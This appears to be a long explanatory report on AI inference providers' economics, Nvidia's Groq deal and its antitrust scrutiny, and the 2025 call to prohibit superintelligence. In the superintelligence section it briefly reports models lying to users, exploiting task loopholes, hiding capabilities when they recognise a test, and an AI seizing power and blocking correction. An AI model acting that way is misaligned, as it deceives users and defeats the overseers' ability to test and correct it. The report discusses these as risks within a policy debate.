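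The five companies raised at least $9.5 billion in 2026, about half of it for Baseten. They have raised at least $10.5 billion since their founding, including $1.8 billion for Fireworks, according to Bordeaux, a fellow at Contrary Research. Anthropic raised more than six times as much in its May round alone. The five companies' highest valuations in closed deals add up to about $88 billion, roughly 6 percent of Anthropic's valuation at its public offering.

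### Why demand might keep growing

Providers expect companies to replace the labs' general models with cheaper ones adapted to a particular job. An insurer might take a small open-weight model, train it further on thousands of old claims, and use it only to sort new ones. Because the model has only this one task, it can be much smaller than Claude or GPT and sort claims just as well as they do.

Baseten reports that leading application companies now spend 30 to 50 percent of their model budgets on custom and further-trained models. At Fireworks, models specialized on customers' own data produce more than 95 percent of tokens. Together AI says its customers' costs are 6 to 60 times lower than closed-model prices, according to Verdict. The high end probably compares a small specialized model with a large general one, so it doesn't show that Together AI can run the same model for a sixtieth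 of the price. All three companies profit from such claims, but their revenue shows that many customers find the savings worth paying for.

Agents increase demand in another way. Suppose that a coding agent fixes a bug in 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record of the task. If the model reads the whole record at every step, it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

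A single question with a short answer might take 2,000 tokens. For an agent's task, a provider that keeps the KV cache between steps has to process only about 100,000 new tokens. Agents therefore bring in a lot of work and give an advantage to providers with good software. Renbarger and Weber say coding assistants have been an important source of the growth in demand so far.

Demand has already exceeded some forecasts. Bordeaux cites an October 2025 projection that spending on generative AI models would rise from $14 billion that year to $39 billion by 2028. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Last summer fal had more requests than it could handle, and its chief executive, Burkay Gur, says it had to limit customers' usage.

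### How much of the revenue they keep

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for these companies are mostly chips. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for a typical subscription software business. Fireworks aims to reach 60 percent by improving its software and keeping its chips in use more of the time.

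That goal is closer than it sounds. A provider that spends $0.21 to generate a million tokens and sells them for $0.42 has a 50 percent margin. If it raises its speed from 4,000 to 5,000 tokens a second, its cost falls to $0.17 and its margin rises to 60 percent. But if rivals make the same improvement and cut their prices by a fifth, the provider has to match them, which returns its margin to 50 percent and gives customers the whole benefit.

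Whether Baseten can justify a $30 billion valuation depends heavily on its profit margin, though a skeptical investor told Renbarger and Weber that venture firms seem to be valuing companies like it on revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter". If Baseten eventually keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit after all costs, and investors then value it at 25 times profit, it would be worth five times its revenue and would need $6 billion a year to reach that valuation. That is about 3.3 times its apparent current revenue, which has just tripled in less than six months. If price competition cuts the margin to 5 percent, it would need $24 billion a year. Growth on the current scale could plausibly bring revenue to $6 billion within a year or two, but $24 billion is about a third of Anthropic's present revenue.

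### Renting chips from competitors

Baseten, Fireworks and Modal lease their chips, so they are exposed to rising rents. If the rent in the earlier example rises from $3 to $4 an hour and the price of tokens stays at $0.42, the gross margin falls from 50 to 33 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the same chips and can sign much larger contracts. The big cloud companies, and smaller ones such as Lambda and Crusoe, rent chips to inference providers and also sell inference themselves.

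A company that owns its chips has an advantage over one that leases them. If owning a chip costs $2 an hour and renting one costs $3, an inference provider that rents needs software that gets 1.5 times as many tokens from each chip to match the owner's cost per token. Providers employ specialists who may well achieve this today. But free programs such as vLLM include most of the standard methods, and cloud companies can hire engineers too. Better chips could also change the comparison, as Nvidia's deal for the staff and technology of the chip startup Groq suggests.

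Leasing lets a provider move to whichever cloud is cheapest, without having to guess which chips it will want in four years. If demand falls, it can let short leases run out, whereas Anthropic must keep paying under its long contracts. Srivastava now plans to buy data center capacity for Baseten, according to Faisal. That would protect the company from rising rents and shortages, but it would also add some of the fixed costs that make slow growth dangerous for a frontier lab.

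### The same customers

The providers' announcements show how easily customers can divide their business. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, is a customer of Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Harvey, a legal AI company, and Notion, which makes workplace software, use both Baseten and Fireworks. Decagon uses both Baseten and Together AI. A company with two suppliers can move work to the cheaper one whenever prices change, especially if both run the same open-weight model.

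Large customers have the most power to do this. Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers by October 2025, and Sacra calculates that they paid an average of roughly $28,000 a year each. But spending varies widely among customers, and Renbarger and Weber report that Fireworks has depended heavily on Cursor. If one customer brought in 30 percent of the company's revenue and moved half its work elsewhere, Fireworks would lose 15 percent of its revenue and still owe rent on the chips it had leased to serve that customer.

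Baseten's existing customers have so far spent more each year. The company reports net revenue retention above 400 percent, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*, which means the customers it had a year ago now spend at least four times as much in total. If its annualized revenue was $200 million then, those customers now account for at least $800 million. More than half of today's estimated $1.8 billion could therefore come from customers who joined within the past year and have had little time to compare suppliers or renegotiate.

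Providers hope that further training will make customers stay. A company whose model learns continually from its own data on one provider's system has more to move than one that only sends prompts. Baseten has bought Parsed, which works on reinforcement learning, and Blaxel, which builds infrastructure for agents. But holding customers' private data creates a risk. In October, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used internal credentials to get into a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs, according to Nexithon Technologies. A breach that exposed a customer's training data would give that customer a much stronger reason to leave than a slightly lower price elsewhere.

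### Depending on other companies' models

These businesses also need other companies to keep publishing good models. Baseten's website advertises Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose Chinese developers pay for the training and also sell access to them. Srivastava told the Wall Street Journal that open-source models are "getting very, very good". The developers could still stop publishing new ones, as Meta did when it replaced Llama with the proprietary Muse.

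If that happened, the providers could still run every model already published, and customers with a narrow task might not need a better one for years. But customers who need the strongest models would return to the labs as the gap widened. Fal has begun to reduce its dependence on newly published models by fine-tuning video models together with their makers, sometimes for licensing fees or a share of revenue.

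Inference providers also make it harder for a frontier lab to slow down alone. When a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, Baseten or Fireworks can soon offer it to thousands of companies that own no chips. If Anthropic delayed its next model for a year, its customers could switch to open-weight models that had caught up in the meantime, and would have to change little more than the address they send requests to. If only the American labs agreed to slow down, they could lose customers in the same way. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to cover the developers of the best open-weight models, most of whom are in China.

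## Nvidia's deal for Groq's staff and technology

Baseten and its competitors make inference cheaper with software, but they mostly run it on Nvidia's chips. Groq, which has no connection with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, designed a chip specifically for inference. Jonathan Ross founded the company in 2016 after helping to create Google's AI chip, the TPU. On December 24, 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire Ross and most of his staff for a reported $20 billion. It was Nvidia's largest deal, although Nvidia did not buy the company.

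### A chip with its memory inside

The main reason chips generate tokens slowly is that they have to keep reading the model's numbers from memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) keep those numbers in separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) keeps them in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the processor itself. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the speed of Groq's memory at about 80 terabytes a second, ten times that of the memory in Nvidia's B200.

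The imaginary chip in the Baseten example needed 20 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model. At 80 terabytes a second, Groq's chips can read it in less than a millisecond, even if they read one at a time. The actual gain in speed is smaller because the chips also have to do the arithmetic and pass results to one another. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of Nvidia's H100.

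Groq also removed much of the waiting between chips. A GPU schedules its operations and data fetches while it is running. For the LPU, a program called a compiler fixes the order of every operation and memory access in advance. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) explains that this schedule also covers the traffic between dozens of linked cards, so data reaches each card at exactly the planned time.

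But SRAM takes up a lot of space on a chip, so each LPU holds only about 230 megabytes. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes around 576 LPUs, in nine racks. One B200, with 192 gigabytes of slower memory, can hold the same model.

The shortage of memory also limits how many people the system can serve at once. The 576 chips hold about 132 gigabytes in total, so if the model takes up 70, 62 are left for the KV caches. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs about 1.3 gigabytes, so the nine racks have room for at most 48 such conversations. The single B200 has room for about 94, but it would answer each of them much more slowly. Groq's design therefore makes most sense for customers who will pay extra for speed, such as a programmer waiting for an agent to finish fifty steps in a row.

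Nvidia's first product based on the technology, the Groq 3 LPX, has 500 megabytes of SRAM on each chip and 256 chips in a rack. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing design, the LPX produces 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that fills at least 64 of the chips. The racks work alongside Nvidia's GPUs. In one arrangement, a smaller model on the LPX quickly drafts tokens and a larger model on the GPUs checks them. This lets Nvidia sell customers the speed of SRAM without requiring them to fit their largest models into it.

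### Seventeen billion dollars or twenty

NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a price of $17 billion, which is $3 billion less than the press reported. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed the other $4 billion within a year. Nvidia hasn't explained the difference, but a likely reason is that the press figure of $20 billion included the Nvidia stock promised to Groq's employees in exchange for their unvested shares. Accountants usually treat stock that people must stay to earn as future pay and leave it out of the purchase price.

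In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the price, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any specific asset. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. The goodwill would also include anything Nvidia paid to get the technology sooner or to keep Groq's team away from a competitor.

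Nvidia could easily afford the deal. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a profit of $120.1 billion in the fiscal year, about seven times the deal's price.

### What was left of Groq

Groq announced that it would continue as an independent company under Simon Edwards, its former finance chief, and that its cloud service would run without interruption. Nvidia had taken no customer contracts, existing products or shares. Groq still had its data centers and the right to use its own designs, but about 90 percent of its employees were leaving, so it had little chance of designing the next chip by itself.

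What remained of Groq became an inference provider. In June 2026 the company announced that it had raised $650 million but did not give a valuation (Groq, 2026). By then Adam Winter had become chief executive, and the company was running 13 data centers that served more than five million developers. It plans to expand toward 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, partly by buying Nvidia's LPX systems, whose chips are based on Groq's own technology.

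Two investors, Disruptive and Infinitum, led the round, and others who had just received money from Nvidia reinvested some of it in Groq. The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers* reports that all the money came from existing investors and that two of them guaranteed the round. The round is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid for the company, although these investors knew Groq well and could have kept their cash.

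### Why not simply buy the company?

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before most acquisitions above a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025, and then wait at least 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the review can take many months. Nvidia had already been through two long reviews. It gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, 17 months after announcing it, because regulators objected. Its much smaller purchase of the software company Run:ai took eight months in 2024, although the European Commission approved it without conditions.

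The notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets, but not hiring. Lawyers generally treat an exclusive license as a purchase of an asset and a non-exclusive one as an ordinary contract. Making a license non-exclusive can therefore help the buyer avoid notification, even if no competitor ever asks for a license. Nvidia announced the LPX on March 16, 2026, less than twelve weeks after the deal. If it had tried to buy Groq outright, it might still have been answering regulators' questions then.

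A buyer of shares also takes on the company's debts, leases and lawsuits, including any it doesn't yet know about. Under a license, those stay with the startup, but the licensee can still be sued. Google made a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, and families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children sued both companies. A federal judge let claims against Google go ahead in one of the cases in 2025, and both companies agreed to settle with the families in January 2026.

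Taxes can be another reason for this structure, because Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from its taxable profits, which a buyer of shares normally can't do. At the federal rate of 21 percent, deducting $14.4 billion saves about $3 billion over fifteen years. The structure can be worse for the seller, because the startup may owe corporate tax on the payment before its shareholders receive anything.

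### Who received the money

Nvidia paid Groq's shareholders as well as the people it hired, whereas Thinking Machines' investors got nothing when Meta hired away founders one at a time. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing people close to the deal, reports that most Groq shareholders would receive payments based on a $20 billion valuation, with about 85 percent paid immediately and the rest during 2026. Investors had put $750 million into Groq that autumn at a valuation of nearly $7 billion. About three months later, their shares would have brought them a little over $2 billion.

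Employees who moved to Nvidia received cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock that would vest over time for their unvested shares. Around 50 of them received the full amount in cash at once. Those who stayed at Groq were also paid for their vested shares and received a stake in the remaining company. Groq waived the one-year vesting cliff for its newest employees.

For example, an engineer who joined eight months before the deal might have a four-year grant of 0.01 percent of the company, worth $2 million at the $20 billion price. She has worked a sixth of the four years, so she would get about $333,000 in cash and about $1.67 million in Nvidia stock that she has to stay to collect. If the vesting cliff had applied, she would have received no cash. The stock gives her a reason to stay, which matters to a buyer that has paid mainly for the workforce.

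Ordinary employees can't count on such terms. Google's two best-known deals of this kind treated them quite differently.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | Staff left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 employees | Payment for vested shares and ownership of much of the remaining company |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others, out of roughly 250 employees | Many expected little or nothing until another company bought the rest |
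| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | About 90 percent of employees | Payment for vested shares and a stake in the remaining company |

Google made a $2.7 billion license payment to Character.AI mainly to rehire Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021. He worked on Google's Gemini models for less than two years before leaving for OpenAI in June 2026.

Employees of Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, had expected OpenAI to buy the company for about $3 billion. That sale would have paid everyone who held shares. When it fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid for a license instead. About half of the money reportedly went to investors and half to the people Google hired. Most of the staff learned on a Friday that their chief executive had left and that they might get nothing. Over the weekend, the AI coding company Cognition agreed to buy the rest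 of the company, gave every employee a share of the proceeds and waived the vesting cliff. Three weeks later, it laid off 30 employees and offered the rest money to leave.

In an ordinary sale, the price per share determines what each employee gets, but in a hire-and-license deal the buyer, founders and investors negotiate the payouts, and nobody represents junior engineers. The Windsurf deal angered many people in Silicon Valley, which may help explain why Groq's terms were so generous five months later. Startups recruit with equity, which would be harder if candidates expected founders to leave with most of the money.

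### The competition case

Hoppe (2026) writes in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?* that American regulators used to pay little attention to large technology companies' deals with startups, but now increasingly suspect some of being killer acquisitions. In a killer acquisition, a company buys a possible competitor to neutralize it.

The Justice Department started looking into the Groq deal shortly after it was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department is investigating whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid antitrust review, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). Under a federal rule, the authorities must disregard any device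 that companies use to escape the notification requirement and judge the substance of the transaction. If Nvidia took nearly all of Groq's workforce and gained the use of all its important technology, the department could argue that Nvidia bought Groq's business and should have reported the purchase.

According to Reuters, the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a full year of fines would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or about 0.1% of the deal's price. A company that expected nothing worse would have little reason to accept a long review. Undoing the deal would be a serious threat, but a court can't easily send engineers back to their old employer.

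Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argue against the deal in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They write that Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for high-end data center GPUs but faces more competition in inference, where Groq was an emerging threat. They also argue that other companies have less reason to license Groq's technology now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia. OpenAI had reportedly been discussing Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's. Those talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to use three gigawatts of Nvidia's inference capacity.

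The point about the engineers is strong, because Nvidia attributed most of the price to the workforce and future development in its accounts. The OpenAI example is weaker, because in January 2026 OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips, so it still had an alternative to Nvidia after losing Groq.

Nvidia calls the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". It has put Groq's technology into a product instead of shelving it, so the deal doesn't look like a killer acquisition in the strict sense. Nvidia can build more of the chips than Groq could, and can link them to GPUs that customers already use. Customers may therefore get a better product, but they will have to buy it from the company that already dominates the market.

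CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Over-deters Acquisitions, Squeezing Smaller Startups and Venture Capital Investors* (2025) that strict enforcement discourages purchases of startups and so hurts the venture firms that fund them. Groq raised about $3.3 billion before the deal, and investors might have put in less if they had thought a large company could never buy it. But they might also put less into the next challenger if they expect Nvidia to absorb the strongest ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether such companies could have survived independently, which can no longer be tested for Groq.

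Delay is becoming a weaker excuse for avoiding merger review. The Justice Department has introduced narrower information requests and a new model timetable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* see these changes as friendlier to business. A company that still avoids notification may be more worried about the review's outcome than about how long it takes.

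European authorities had already considered whether hiring a team can count as a merger. In 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of the startup Inflection and hired most of its staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this was a merger under British law, then cleared it because it did little harm to competition. The European Commission and Germany's competition authority regarded it as a merger in substance, but neither could review it. Inflection did too little business in Europe, and a court ruling that September had stopped the Commission from taking cases that national authorities had no power to review. The same reasoning would probably make the Groq deal a merger in Europe, but an authority would still need jurisdiction over it.

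American regulators have investigated such deals but have not settled how to treat them. The Federal Trade Commission began examining the Inflection deal in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Character.AI a year later. In January 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would check whether companies were using such deals to evade review.

### A higher price for Groq's rivals

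The deal removed one competitor from the market for inference chips and gave investors in the others a price to cite. Suppose an investor thinks a chip startup has a one in five chance of selling itself to a larger company. That chance is worth $1.4 billion if she expects a price of $7 billion and $4 billion if she expects $20 billion, even though the startup's chips are the same in both cases.

SambaNova's valuation rose the most. Its chip combines SRAM with two larger, slower kinds of memory, and Patel and Singh report that 16 of the chips can run a 70-billion-parameter model. In December 2025 Intel was reportedly discussing buying the whole company for about $1.6 billion, including its debt. Those talks failed, and SambaNova has since raised $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, nearly seven times the price discussed with Intel.

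Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, as much as about 190 of Groq's original chips. Investors valued the company at $8.1 billion in September 2025 and $23 billion in February 2026. The Groq deal and the OpenAI contract, under which Cerebras will supply 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028, both came between those rounds. The contract probably affected the valuation more, since it would bring Cerebras revenue, while the Groq deal only suggested what a buyer might pay.

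Etched designs chips solely for transformer models. It reportedly raised about $500 million in January 2026 at a valuation of around $5 billion, within weeks of the Groq deal. A round that large usually takes longer to arrange, so Etched's investors may have largely agreed on the price before that deal.

Demand for inference was also rising quickly across the industry. Baseten's valuation rose as much as sixfold during 2026, even though it designs no chips and the price of a chip company should have little effect on its value. Groq's sale price may have helped its rivals raise money, but they would probably have become much more valuable even without it.

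## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. At the time, investors were paying ever higher prices for shares in AI companies, several of which were trying to build superintelligence.

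The signatories differ widely in politics and profession. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures early on and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

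### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The Future of Life Institute had asked for something more modest in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. According to Fortune (2023), early signers included Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building models itself.

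No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI a few months later. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, compared with 134,015 so far for the 2025 statement.

The 2023 request set a minimum length for the pause but no conditions for resuming training. The 2025 statement instead sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, with no date. It also seems to restrict much less, since companies could keep building any AI short of superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

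In practice, a ban might have to cover much more than superintelligence itself. Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, so a regulator has to set the limit well below any amount that might. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty with such a limit. The institute has long warned about such systems. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, because a country that stopped alone would expect others to overtake it.

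At the prices assumed for Alder, the imaginary lab, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations costs about $2.2 million. Alder's run was fifty times larger, and DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the limit. Under this treaty, companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones at anything near the present scale. Some of the statement's signatories probably want a looser rule, and the statement, which is one sentence long, does not specify which rule to adopt.

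### The argument

The case for the ban goes roughly like this:

1. Companies may soon build AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work.
2. Nobody can yet show that people would stay in control of it.
3. If people lost control, they might never get it back.
4. The people who would live with the results have not agreed to the attempt.
5. Developers should therefore wait.

The danger of losing control and the lack of consent are separate reasons to wait. If researchers proved that superintelligence would always obey its makers, that danger would be much smaller, but most people would still have had no say in whether anyone should build it.

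### Is it close, and what exactly is it?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives two reasons to think superintelligence is possible. Evolution is unlikely to have brought humans to the upper limit of intelligence, and thinking seems to be a kind of information processing that does not need a biological brain. He thinks the timing is much more open to debate. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates of when AI will take over AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

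Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2025 that language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, but they have improved so much since then that this is hard to maintain. A stronger objection is based on how labs train them. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so models improve fastest at work that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can grade a ten-year business plan that way. A system could therefore be far better than any mathematician and still be worse than a good manager, and the gap might last for decades.

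But much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, and models improve fastest at this kind of work. If AI systems became superhuman at it, they might find ways to close the other gaps. The argument for waiting also holds if there is only a fair chance that superintelligence is close, because the preparations would take years.

The definition of superintelligence is a more practical problem. The statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that beat everyone at 80 percent of tasks would be illegal only under the press release's definition, and no one has an agreed list of tasks to count. A law would have to use something measurable instead, such as the amount of compute, and would then forbid some harmless systems and probably miss some dangerous ones.

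### Can anyone show that it would stay under control?

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can write a goal into a model's weights by hand or predict with certainty how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Models still sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent it.

Häggström doubts that testing can settle the matter. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Developers can therefore trust a good result only if they already have reason to trust the model, which he calls circular and "strictly speaking, useless". That goes too far, since a failed test still reveals a danger, but he is right that a passed test proves little about a model able to cheat.

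Estimates of the danger are guesses, but many are high. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

Critics of the ban can reply that scientists may never reach a consensus on safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. If so, a ban on building it would also block the research that could end the ban. Bostrom adds that people might put off the decision forever, because they would have the same reasons to say "not today" each time the date arrived.

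Supporters can point out that broad consensus does not mean unanimity and that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models. If most experts still thought the system unsafe after decades of work, that would also be a good reason not to build it. But nobody has specified which scientists would count or how many would have to agree. Without such a rule, a determined minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely, and how bad that would be depends on what people would lose by waiting.

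### A mistake that nobody could correct

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars and even new biological weapons. They treat loss of control differently because an AI capable of taking power could also stop people from taking it back. A developer that waits can still build its system after learning that it would have been safe, but one that goes ahead and is wrong about safety may leave nobody able to try again.

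The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to one model at a time. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 releases. The risks of similar models are not independent, but companies that each accept a small risk can still create a large one together.

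### Nobody asked

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström admits that this rule would not work for a technology that affects everyone, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto and stop most technical progress. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters know enough about it to choose.

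This argument holds even without a catastrophe. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly and killed nobody could still do every job better and more cheaply than people. Most people would then lose their work and bargaining power, while a few companies or governments would gain enormous influence. Many people might welcome that world if its wealth were widely shared, but others would refuse it on any terms, and the companies building the technology have no obvious right to decide for them.

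The public didn't vote on the steam engine or the internet, but those technologies spread over decades, so governments could regulate them as they learned their effects. The demand for consent in advance is strongest if superintelligence would leave no such opportunity, so it depends partly on the claim that the change could be irreversible. The demand also applies to a delay, because patients whose diseases superintelligence might cure have not consented to one.

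### What the time would be for

The signers of the 2023 letter wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside auditors would enforce. They also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of compute, make developers liable for harm, pay for safety research and prepare for economic disruption. In 2025 Bengio added a more ambitious task: finding out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Häggström's elections would also take time, since parties would need to take positions on AI and voters to hear the arguments.

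All this would take longer than six months. Countries could perhaps agree on auditing rules in a year or two, but Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades, and the AI Futures Project has since proposed a delay until 2040. In the meantime, the statement's supporters want companies to build controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

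### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure disease and aging, so each year of delay could lead to many avoidable deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his paper, he considers only the interests of people alive today.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

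(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Developers can also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom uses his next model to find the best launch date. If a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting one year lowers the risk to 45 percent. That raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points for everyone still alive. During that year 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better.

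As the risk falls, removing a tenth of it helps less and less. Bostrom's equations imply that people should stop waiting when

risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 in this example). In this model, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, until research has reduced the chance of killing everyone to 18.6 percent, and then launch.

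| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care 3 percent less about each further year, the wait in the example grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years, and with no safety progress they should never accept a 50 percent risk. If safety research speeds up once the system exists, the best pause often comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The statement's signatories, by contrast, want development to stop before the system exists.

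He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret or military projects, or better chips might pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. A strictly enforced international ban might become permanent, since the work could not continue anywhere. He warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to what Bostrom leaves out, including future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom once estimated that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10^14 lives on average, as many as die in 1.6 million years at today's rate. Almost any delay that made the launch safer would then be worth it, so the result depends largely on whom one counts.

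Häggström also thinks that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life at a substantial risk of extinction. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's models do mostly add up years of life and give little weight to other things people want, such as the survival of humanity. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they go ahead, and Bostrom never discusses consent.

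Bostrom argued in an online reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations, and that philosophers should work out what each serious moral view implies. He is right about government budgets, but a government that neglects future generations can still be unwilling to risk human extinction.

How much people would lose by delaying superintelligence also depends on what weaker AI can do for medicine. Bostrom accepts that it might be best to wait 50 years if people became confident that other methods would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. The medical tools that the statement's supporters want could therefore greatly reduce what people would lose under their proposal. But a compute limit as low as the one in the draft treaty might make those tools harder to build.

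### What Americans have told pollsters

The institute published a poll along with its statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Sixty-four percent thought that companies should never develop "superhuman AI" or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 percent must have supported both, and evidently did not see a pause and slow development as alternatives.

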